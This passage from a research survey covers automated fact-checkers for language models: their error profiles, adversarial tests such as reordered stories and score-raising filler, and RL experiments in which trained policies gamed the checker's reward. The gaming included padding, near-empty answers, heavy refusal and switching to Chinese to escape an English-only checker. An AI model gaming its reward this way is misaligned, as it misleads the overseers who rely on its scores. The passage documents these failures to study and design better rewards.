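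They then calibrated an automated judge on the experts' labels. It tended to reject too many claims, so senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For example, the judge correctly rejected a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, because some remained. Including the claims that both the judge and the experts marked false, Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the judge's rejections were correct or defensible.

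This is good evidence that a machine can catch errors that experts overlook. However, the review covered only rejections, so it would have missed any falsehood that both the judge and the experts accepted. A policy could keep producing those falsehoods without penalty. The judge also runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 ranked best on the benchmark, with a false claim in 8.9% of its answers, against 24.6% to 42.9% for the other three models. GPT-5.5 may really be that much better, but the same gap could appear if the judge shared its errors.

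Other studies find that machines have the most trouble where people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators on various text-labelling tasks. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models matched another human annotator about 89% of the time on texts people agreed about and 66% on texts they disagreed about. *DeepFact* (2026) tested PhD-level specialists by hiding claims with known answers among the ones they were checking in long research reports. Some of the hidden claims were genuine sentences that the researchers had altered, for example by reversing cause and effect. The study concluded that unassisted experts are unreliable at this task.

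Benchmark designers often respond by removing the claims people disagree about. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, kept only samples on which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave identical labels to every claim. Agreement between human annotators then rose from 0.80 to 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, another scale on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This filtering is reasonable for comparing methods on reliable labels. But accuracy on the remaining claims is weak evidence of accuracy on the removed ones, and a policy in training can still make both kinds of claim.

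### Equal accuracy, different errors

Even if every label were right, a single accuracy figure would not show how a checker behaves. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five checkers on 14 sets of claims paired with documents. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so two checkers with the same balanced accuracy have the same J.

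GPT-4-turbo and the specialized checker Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had similar average balanced accuracies, 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often rejected different claims. On five of the 14 datasets, both rejected fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. On a dataset of expert questions and answers, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while the rates for Bespoke-MiniCheck were about 53% and 68%. Both had a J of about 0.21, but GPT-4-turbo accepted more unsupported claims and Bespoke-MiniCheck rejected more supported ones.

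These differences affect conclusions about the systems being checked. On a set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the remaining room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, while a version of MiniCheck with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2. Judging whole summaries, where a single unsupported sentence fails the summary, increased these errors to 18.3 and 21.2 points. On eight datasets with answers from several systems, GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of pairwise comparisons and Bespoke-MiniCheck 20%. In these cases the checkers missed real differences or found spurious ones, but they never ranked a system higher when the human labels showed it was significantly worse.

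Godbole and Jia also found that the checkers relied on wording shared with the source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied much of the source's phrasing, and they tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. A policy can control how closely it copies, so training could reinforce this systematic error. The five checkers are old by current standards, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But the advice to test a checker on the kind of text it will grade still holds, because the same checker overestimated error rates on some datasets and underestimated them on others.

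### Which claims resist checking

Part of the disagreement comes from careless reading or poor search, and better annotators could reduce it. The rest comes from the claims themselves. These examples come from the datasets in this section:

| Kind of claim | Example | Why evidence may not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "If such an incident really did occur, the truth will come to light" (Niwa and colleagues) | The outcome lies in the future, and the condition may never be met |
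| Advice or value | "The government should be more transparent" (Niwa and colleagues) | Evidence can inform the judgment but cannot make it |
| Vague quantity | "Most states openly say" something (Wilde and colleagues) | People set different thresholds for "most" and "openly" |
| Causal reading | "This is due to exercise strengthening the heart muscle" (Seo and colleagues) | The sentence does not identify "this", and a source may confirm both facts but not that one caused the other |
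| No public record | Parties reached a non-public agreement (Niwa and colleagues) | Only the people involved know |
| Absence | The weather agency has not announced extreme heat from April (Niwa and colleagues) | A search can fail to find an announcement but cannot show that none exists |

Some of these claims become checkable when reworded. Niwa and colleagues treat the claim that Japan allocates "a large budget" to scholarships for foreign students as unevaluable, but they treat a version that states the amount, 22.2 billion yen, as factual. A checker can then verify the amount but not whether it is large, so a writer can attach a debatable adjective to a correct number and the number will still pass.

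Claims that an event did not happen need a special rule. Niwa and colleagues told annotators to label such a claim as supported if the pages contained no trace of the event. A claim that the event had happened would get "not enough information" from the same pages. The rule is sensible for a weather warning, which would appear on approved sites if it existed, but less so for a secret agreement.

Ambiguity also arises when the evidence is available. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a statement says that a betting company apologized, and the document quotes its spokesperson: "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." Readers can reasonably disagree about whether this was an apology. In another, the document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds and the statement says "around 198". Seo and colleagues attribute 37.7% of their ambiguous cases to contextual gaps, such as a document that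 gives only a surname, and 29.6% to wording with more than one reading.

The boundary between fact and judgment is uncertain. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies reviewers' comments on scientific papers and excludes errors of judgment, such as being wrong about whether a concern is important. Two of the researchers independently decided whether 178 mistaken comments contained a factual error, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.70. The remaining comments were still hard to check. One complained that a method had been tried only on a model nobody could access, but the paper's appendix reported results from a public one. Given a comment with an error and one without, GPT-5.5 rated the faulty one as less likely to be correct in only 63% to 68% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

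*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) checks claims in conversations and sorts those it cannot verify into four groups: contradicted claims, claims lacking evidence, out-of-scope claims (mostly opinions and personal experiences) and abstentions, such as "I don't know". Three linguistics students applied the same categories to 888 claims from conversations in four existing datasets. They labelled 418 as verifiable, 213 as lacking evidence, 227 as out of scope, 22 as abstentions and 8 as contradicted.

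The students agreed with each other far more (alpha of 0.83) than the news experts did (0.39). The students' task was easier because they only had to compare each claim with one short document and the conversation, while the experts had to decide whether a claim was true given everything they could find. People can agree closely on whether a document supports a claim and still disagree on whether the claim is true.

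The students' verdicts differed from the datasets' original labels in 26.4% of the conversational turns. In 52 turns, they found something unverifiable that the original annotators had not flagged. Of these, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims, which are plainly errors that people had missed. The other 18 contained subjective or uncertain statements, which are errors only if an opinion should count as a failure to verify. Splitting each turn into claims may have led the students to read more carefully than the earlier annotators, though Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions could also explain the result.

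### Scoring the unsettled claims

A benchmark can set unsettled claims aside, but a training reward has to give every answer a score. Suppose an answer makes ten claims. The available evidence supports five of them, contradicts one and is silent on three, and the tenth is an opinion. A precision score like VeriScore's drops the opinion and gives 5/9. Another possible rule, which researchers have also used as a training reward, fails an answer if the evidence contradicts any claim and passes it otherwise. It gives this answer 0. Editing the answer changes the two scores in different ways:

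| Version of the answer | Precision | Pass unless contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 5/9 = 0.56 | 0 |
| Contradicted claim deleted | 5/8 = 0.63 | 1 |
| Three claims without evidence deleted | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0 |
| Contradicted claim replaced by an invention that no source mentions | 5/9 = 0.56 | 1 |
| Contradicted claim deleted and two such inventions added | 5/10 = 0.50 | 1 |

Deleting the known falsehood helps under both rules. But under the precision rule, the policy gains more by deleting the three claims without evidence, even if all three are true. The other rule doesn't penalize those claims, or any number of made-up ones that no source contradicts.

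Let s be the probability that the checker finds support for a new claim and c the probability that it finds a contradiction. If the answer's current precision is P, adding the claim raises the expected precision only if s is greater than P. Under the pass-or-fail rule, adding the claim multiplies the answer's chance of passing by 1 − c. A true fact recorded only in a paper archive has an s near 0, so adding it lowers the expected precision as a falsehood would. A made-up claim about the same archive has a c near 0, so adding it barely lowers the chance of passing.

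The precision rule rejects every claim that no source addresses, so its J on these claims is 0. The pass-or-fail rule accepts them all, so p = 1, n = 0 and J is also 0. Switching rules changes which error the checker makes, but not how well it separates true claims from false ones.

This choice affects many claims. Of the evaluable claims in JSFactCheckBench, evidence supports 53% and does not contradict 86%. In the conversations that Lewis and colleagues studied, the figures are 65% and 99% once opinions and abstentions are removed, so a developer could report either number as the accuracy without changing any labels. The gap there is so large partly because each claim had only a short document to support it.

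Checkers can at least distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, instructs its judge to call a claim refuted only if the evidence states something incompatible with it. Without this instruction, a judge can count unmentioned claims as false, which inflates the error rate. VeriScore merges the two categories, and in an audit by Amatya and colleagues, human annotators confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

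Partial credit is a compromise. *Nomad* (2026), a system that writes research reports, scores a claim 0.25 if its cited sources cannot be retrieved. If each of the three claims without evidence gets 0.25, each supported claim gets 1 and the contradicted claim gets 0, the example scores (5 + 3 × 0.25)/9 = 0.64. This penalizes true but obscure claims less than VeriScore's rule does. But replacing the contradicted claim with an invented one that nobody can check still raises the score to 0.67.

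*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) reports three separate figures: the share of all important claims that the evidence fully supports, the share that a checker could assess, and the support rate among those it could assess. In the example, leaving out the opinion, these are 5/9, 6/9 and 5/6. If the system hid the source that contradicts its false claim, the third figure would rise to 5/5, which looks like an improvement. The first would stay at 5/9 and the second would fall to 5/9, so a reader could see that the checker could assess fewer claims.

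Separate figures work well in a report to a person, but the training algorithms described so far need a single number for each answer. To set that number, someone has to decide how many obscure truths are worth losing to keep out one falsehood that nobody can check. The right trade-off probably differs between a guide to drug doses and a history of a village, and no fact-checker can find it by searching for evidence.

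## Constructed tests: misleading text that passes the check

Researchers can partly avoid annotators' mistakes by writing the faulty text themselves. If they alter an accurate summary in a known way, they know the right verdict in advance. They can also create errors that rarely appear in a random sample of answers.

### True statements in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025). GPT-4o-mini split each summary into a chronological list of events. A program shuffled the list, and the model then retold the events one at a time, treating each as having happened after the ones before it. The new version contains only true events but tells them in a false order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, and she later goes out with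 John. The reordered version puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

The difficulty depends on the share of event pairs that the shuffle reversed, from 80–90% at the easiest level to 5–15% at the hardest. Two people checked 200 of the false stories. At every level, at least 96% had a changed meaning and at least 98% kept the original events intact.

Each evaluator then scored true and false summaries against the full script or book text, which averaged about 4,200 words. The figures below give the chance, in percent, that a random true summary outscores a random false one, so 50 is no better than guessing:

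| Evaluator | Unit it checks | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Single claims | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | Claims and their order | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better at judging whole texts. A better model would not help FActScore, though, because even if it judged every claim perfectly, true and false stories would all score 100% and the comparison would still be 50.

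DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptive facts and checks each against the source. It then sorts the confirmed events twice, once as the source orders them and once as the summary does. If α is the share of facts that are events, the score is

α × (share of events confirmed) × (share of event pairs in the right order) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptive facts confirmed).

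If a story's eight events and two descriptive facts are all true, but the story is false because it reverses half of the event pairs, FActScore gives it 1, while DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. In practice, DoveScore's average is only one point above that of GPT-4o-mini given the whole text, and it does slightly worse at the hardest level. DoveScore also relies on GPT-4o-mini for the sorting, which Zheng and colleagues say is the step that most needs work.

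### What readers infer

Factual precision depends only on which claims an answer contains, so rearranging them cannot change it. It also does not penalize an answer for leaving out a fact it should have included. The recall term in F1@K does not help, because it does not depend on which claims are missing. Newer claim splitters partly help. The one Niwa and colleagues used writes out time, cause and comparison when a sentence only implies them, so a judge can check some of these relations as claims.

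Even a checker with perfect logic can accept text that implies something false. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, discuss systems that translate claims into formulas and test whether they follow from verified premises. Their simplest example is "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Most readers take this to mean that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, both halves of the sentence are still true, and a logical check accepts it. In another example, the verified premise that tariffs for France will rise by 10% logically entails that tariffs will rise for France or some other European countries. But a reader will conclude that other countries may face higher tariffs, which the premise does not support.

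In *SoK*, a survey of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) accept this objection as a real limit on the field. They treat soundness as a semantic property, which concerns what a text states, and misleadingness as a pragmatic one, which concerns what a reader takes from it. They point out that a professional fact-checker's job includes catching claims that are technically true but misleading. They also found no criterion in the literature for when splitting a claim into parts preserves its truth.

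Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model list the inferences that readers are likely to draw, checking those as well, and lowering the score for each one that fails. They did not test the idea, and they acknowledge that the model may produce inferences nobody would draw. It would also reintroduce an LLM judge, which would have to predict what readers will infer as well as compare texts.

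The evidence is better for checks aimed directly at omissions. In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) assembled 15,000 political claims, including half-truths that are accurate but leave out important context. Their system infers what a claim is meant to suggest and estimates how much the omitted context matters. Adding it to existing fact-checkers raised their F1 score on half-true claims by up to 16 points. The kind of information omitted matters as well as the amount. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can make a set of true facts misleading even when many of the facts remain.

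Wording can also mislead the checker itself. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) found that persuasive rewording makes fact-checking models of up to 8 billion parameters much less accurate, even when they have the right evidence.

### Arithmetic on company filings

The objection about implied meaning has less force when a claim is a number. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks answers to questions such as what Apple's total operating expenses were in its 2025 financial year. It uses the machine-readable tags that US companies attach to figures in their filings to find the two components, $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for sales and administration. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, but never from the answer being checked.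 A solver then compares the answer with the sum, $62,151 million, allowing only for rounding. If VeriFin cannot establish a figure or a formula, it abstains.

On a set of 600 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 92 wrong answers. VeriFin accepted none of them, while the other methods accepted between 6 and 92. Across the six models tested on these questions, VeriFin gave a verdict on 1,375 wrong answers and rejected them all. Kekatos and colleagues cite the Claude Haiku 4.5 result as 600 incorrect claims, but 600 is the number of questions. A citation check would catch this mistake only if it checked whether the source supports the claim.

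The contrast between VeriFin and an LLM judge is most striking for answers from the model Qwen3-30B. VeriFin accepted 304 right answers, rejected 63 and accepted no wrong ones, so n is about 0.17, p is 0 and Youden's index J is about 0.83. The judge accepted 166 right answers and 87 wrong ones, so its n is about 0.55, its p is about 0.38 and its J is only 0.08.

These questions suit VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built them from the same calculation links in the filings that VeriFin can consult. On two other datasets, it still accepted no answer known to be wrong, but it abstained on 18% to 51% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. Its rejections also become less informative as models improve. GPT-5.5 got only 3 of the 600 questions wrong, and VeriFin rejected those 3 along with 37 right answers. In one false rejection, it compared a correct figure for 2025 with data for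 2026.

VeriFin works because accountants have already tagged the figures and professional bodies have defined the formulas, which settles most of what a judge would have to decide. Hall and colleagues excluded questions that call only for qualitative interpretation, so the test does not cover an answer that correctly reports a rise in profit but omits that it came from selling a building. The wrong answers were also ordinary mistakes that no model had learned to tailor to VeriFin's gaps. *FinVerify* (2026), a later system evaluated partly on the same answers, warns of "false assurance" and passes its flags to a human reviewer instead of approving answers by itself.

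### Omissions when the full context is known

A checker can look for omissions if it has a list of what the answer could have mentioned. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) gets this list by splitting the context given to the model into single facts, whereas FActScore splits the answer. In one scenario, a model promotes a college, and the context shows that the college has low enrolment and no elite partnerships. DECOR weights each fact's importance from 1 to 3 (decisive). A language model then scores how far the answer omits each fact, distorts it, deflects attention from it or blurs it with vague language. The average of the four scores, weighted by each fact's importance, gives a deception index.

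The researchers tested DECOR on 600 answers that DeepSeek-R1 gave in scenarios designed to encourage deception. Two experts had labelled each answer and agreed closely. With GPT-4o as the judge, DECOR gave a deceptive answer a higher index than an honest one 93.5% of the time. The best competing method scored 93.1%, and simply asking GPT-4o whether an answer was deceptive scored 89.9%, so most of DECOR's success comes from giving the judge the context. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, DECOR scored 97.4%.

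Results were much worse on 47 longer conversations, at 65.4%. This sample is too small to estimate the rate precisely, but the best competing method reached only 59.7%, and two simpler judges did worse than chance.

Cai and colleagues could give DECOR all the relevant facts because each scenario supplied them. An open question comes with no such set of facts. A search engine could suggest facts about a drug or a war, but someone would still have to decide which ones a fair answer must include.

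### Filler that raises the score

Reordered stories and half-truths get past a checker without improving an answer's score. Padding actually raises it. An answer that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times has perfect factual precision, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE*. They wrote a few examples of biographies that state the obvious or repeat themselves, had a model generate more, and fine-tuned two small models to write in these styles. Core, their remedy, selects which claims to count before the checker verifies them:

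| Source of the biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary answers | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, tuned to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2, a 2019 model with little information about most of these people, outscored Mistral's ordinary answers by 28 points. Filler can also hide errors. When the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in accurate biographies and then added enough filler, the corrupted versions scored higher than the originals, though never when Core was used.

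Core discards any claim that another selected claim already implies. It weights each remaining claim by −log P, where P is the claim's estimated probability given a statement that is true of nearly everyone in the domain, such as "this person exists". More surprising claims therefore get more weight. A claim with P = 0.95 weighs about 0.05, and one with P = 0.01 weighs about 4.6. Core then picks the set of compatible claims with the highest total weight. The method also catches answers that hedge by listing alternatives. For "The coin lands head and tail", it keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the answer gets no credit for the half that is right.

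The remedy has its own weak points. A person or a model has to write the list of obvious statements for each domain, and other models have to estimate the probabilities and detect which claims imply others. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that the remedy stops every form of padding.

Filler can raise a score without containing any facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for word pairs that were common in highly rated summaries and derived the fragment "the document discusses" from them. On a scale from 0 to 1, four of the six metrics tested scored this fragment, or a sentence asserting that the summary matched the document, more than 0.2 higher than the actual summaries. Adding either one to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In a hand-picked example, adding the fragment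 raised MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49.

When GPT-4o-mini was prompted as a judge, the filler barely changed its ratings, but it relied partly on facts from its training instead of the source. It rated a true but unsupported summary above one that matched the source in 3.1% of cases when the source contradicted well-known facts, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. An LLM judge therefore fixes the filler problem but can wrongly reject faithful summaries of fiction or recent news.

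### Which of these texts would training reward?

A policy has a reason to produce misleading text only if the text scores better than what it already writes. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, of which the checker supports six:

| Version of the answer | Factual precision |
|---|---|
| As written | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Events rearranged into a false story | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| A caveat that the checker supports deleted | 5/9 = 0.56 |
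| A caveat that the checker cannot confirm deleted | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Ten obvious truths added | 16/20 = 0.80 |

Rearranging events does not change the reward, so training a policy on precision would not teach it to put events in the wrong order. Nor would it correct a model that already confuses causes and effects. Deleting a caveat, like deleting any other claim, raises the reward only when the checker cannot confirm it, which is probably common for caveats about uncertainty or rare exceptions. Padding raises the reward most, and adding off-topic truths would work in the same way.

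Padding should also be easy for a policy to find, since most models occasionally write an obvious sentence, whereas a policy might never produce "the document discusses" at the end of a biography. Jiang and colleagues used examples to teach their models to pad, and Ramprasad and Wallace added their phrases by hand. Both showed that a checker can reward empty text, but neither trained a policy on the checker's score to see whether it would start padding by itself.

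## Training experiments with a fact-checker as the reward

Several teams have trained open models, mostly with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using a fact-checker's score as the reward. The models learned ways to raise the score without giving better answers.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues, whose faster version of VeriScore made such training practical, started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first taught it to write out its reasoning before answering, and then trained it with a variant of GRPO on about 4,000 synthetic factual questions. If VeriScore finds S of an answer's T claims supported, the reward is

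S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW.

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail, at a diminishing rate. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and the judge's preference. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

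Chen and colleagues added the second term because rewarding precision alone favors answers with few claims, and the third because a model rewarded for detail could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. In an early run, the model did a milder version of this. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it said he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

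They trained the model with different combinations of the three terms and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
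| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone halved the number of unsupported claims, but GPT-4o judged the answers worse than the untrained model's. The answers did not get shorter, contrary to expectation, perhaps because the reward's denominator adds 1 to the number of claims. A single supported claim therefore scores only 1/2, while twenty out of twenty score 20/21, or about 0.95.

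A small bonus for detail raised precision further, even though a more detailed answer has more chances to be wrong. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question, which raised the scores for both precision and detail. Replacing the detail bonus with the relevance term brought the win rate above 50%, and precision stayed 23 points above the untrained model's. A larger bonus for detail brought the problem back.

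The reward therefore worked only after Chen and colleagues added an LLM judge of general quality, the kind of evaluator that fact-checking was supposed to improve on. But this judge has an easier job than a rater who must catch errors. A rater must know or look up the right date to spot a wrong one, but anyone can see that a page about immigration law doesn't answer a question about a man.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, found the same conflict with another checker, FActScore. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that already wrote out its reasoning. Using FActScore as the only factual reward raised that score from 48.7% to 57.6%, but the trained model's answers won only about 30% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised the win rates on two sets of questions to 70.3% and 61.5%,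 with a FActScore of 53.9%.

Rewarding detail helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. This is likely because the S/(T + 1) term already rewarded longer lists of claims, so a further bonus mostly added filler. LLM judges also tend to rate long answers higher, which may explain part of the higher win rates that Li and colleagues report.

The researchers' preferred reward replaces live fact-checking with a checklist. They asked the base model each question eight times, kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, removed duplicates and unimportant items, and rewarded the policy for covering the remaining claims. A small model trained on verified claims scores whether the policy's claims are true. This reward still includes a general model of human preferences, with a weight of 0.1.

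### Failing an answer for any contradiction

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a different team, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), blames the sliding scale. Their reward is 0 if the retrieved documents contradict anything in the answer and 1 otherwise, so an honest "I don't know" earns a 1. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each question by searching with an existing answer to it. During training, a search program picks eight passages from those pages, and the model Qwen3-32B checks the whole answer against them for contradictions. This is two to four times as fast as VeriScore because it doesn't split the answer into claims.

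The team compared this reward with others on Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which an LLM judge approximates people's preferences between answers:

| Reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| LLM judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
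| Any contradiction fails | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training on an LLM judge's ratings of overall quality made long answers slightly less accurate, so such a judge cannot replace a fact-checker. The binary reward cut errors the most and barely changed the AlpacaEval score. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly dropped claims that would have been wrong.

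This result is stronger than it first appears because the test was stricter than the reward. The reward does not penalize invented claims that no document addresses, but the test counted a claim as incorrect unless the evidence supported it. If the policy had filled its answers with invented claims that couldn't be checked, the error rate would have risen.

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a binary reward resists hacking because it gives no partial credit for changes of style. It also removes the incentive to surround errors with obvious truths, because a single contradicted claim fails the whole answer. If the retrieved passages are irrelevant, every answer passes, so the poor retrieval doesn't push the policy in any direction.

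A binary reward isn't enough by itself. The team also tried rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicts, a factuality rating from 0 to 10, and a pass mark of 0.5 on VeriScore. The policy learned to exploit each one, and general quality suffered. The team concludes that the judge must assess the whole answer and give a binary verdict.

But an all-or-nothing verdict favors short answers. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being contradicted, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time, one with 14 claims 49%, and one with a single claim 95%. In the reward scheme, only the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which already writes full answers, counteracts this. In one of the team's ablations, a policy trained with a penalty weight of 0.001 wrote brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Tripling the weight prevented this.

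The comparison with VeriScore probably makes the binary reward look better than it is. The team's description of the VeriScore baseline does not mention the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added to protect answer quality. The team also says that it stopped training when a model lost more than 10% on any of ten general benchmarks, which partly guarantees the finding that general ability survived. Yet the VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so the rule does not seem to have protected both models equally.

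### Shortcuts in a medical search agent

When the policy could also decide whether to search, it learned a sequence of reward hacks. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer health questions using a search tool over medical literature. Their reward multiplies a score for matching a reference answer by 1 + φ, where φ is the average of the checker's verdicts on the claims in the model's answer. A supported claim counts +1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, each scaled by the checker's confidence.

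With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130. The shorter answers made fewer claims that could be contradicted. When the question was whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the model's answer was "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes," which the checker marked as fully supported.

Each repair exposed another shortcut:

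| Shortcut | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very short answers | Penalty for answers under 50 characters | Average length rises to 216 characters |
| No search in 98% of cases | Bonus of 0.1 for searching | The model searches in 96.6% of cases, but length falls back to 141 characters |
| Answers in Chinese, which the English-only checking prompt could not handle | Instruction to answer in English | The model returns to English |

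A weaker checker, a small classifier trained on clinical sentence pairs, did not set off this sequence. Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal trains better answers than a strong one, but their evidence is thin. The policy trained with the classifier scored 0.600 for similarity to physicians' answers, and the one trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.591. They concede that this gap is within the noise, and they trained each model only once. The classifier also gave a strong signal to another model, Qwen3-4B, rating 85.3% of its claims as supported, and that model did not collapse. The two policies' support rates on Qwen2.5-7B, 54.0% and 86.1%, are also hard to compare because the paper is unclear about whether the same checker produced both.

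A third checker served as a control because it labelled more than 97% of claims neutral, so φ stayed near zero and the policy learned nothing from the verdicts. When GPT-4o-mini checked that policy's answers, it labelled 80.1% of the claims supported, only six points fewer than for the policy trained on its own verdicts. Similarity to the physicians' answers was 0.599, well above the untrained model's 0.538. Ji and colleagues attribute this improvement to the checking routine, which made the model produce properly formatted answers. Most of the apparent benefit of fact-checking in this experiment therefore did not depend on the verdicts.

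### An independent reproduction

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five published methods for making models more factual, and none reproduced in full. They then used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on the same questions with the same judges. One method, from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, uses a VeriScore reward. FLAME and FactAlign use a fact-checker before training to sort answers into better and worse ones. KnowRL and FAITH mainly reward correct answers to short questions, but also give credit for refusing to answer.

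| Method | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision counting only relevant claims as correct | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| VeriScore reward | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

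Only two improvements on the long answers were statistically significant, both after the relevance filter was applied. FAITH had higher precision than the untrained model, but its biographies were about three words long, because it had learned to be brief from example answers before reinforcement learning began. The VeriScore-trained model's F1@K on biographies rose by 0.017. That model's large drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, also came from training on example answers, since its accuracy was already 23.6% before reinforcement learning.

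KnowRL's reward can favor refusing over answering. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. If the model is right with probability a, an attempt earns 2a − (1 − a) = 3a − 1 on average, so refusing pays better whenever a is below two thirds. Four of the five runs by Amatya and colleagues ended with the model refusing at least 97% of the time. The other run, which followed the published recipe, did not. But the model that KnowRL's developers released refused 93.0% of 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, yet its accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because the metric excludes refusals.

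The VeriScore reward has a similar gap when the model lacks information about a subject. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the trained model wrote that it had no information about him, then added that garden designers consider climate and soil, and listed some famous designers. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. If the model had stopped after its first statement, the answer would have contained no claims and scored 0. The relevance term could add at most 0.1, so the shorter answer would still have scored far lower. Asked about a humorist named Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

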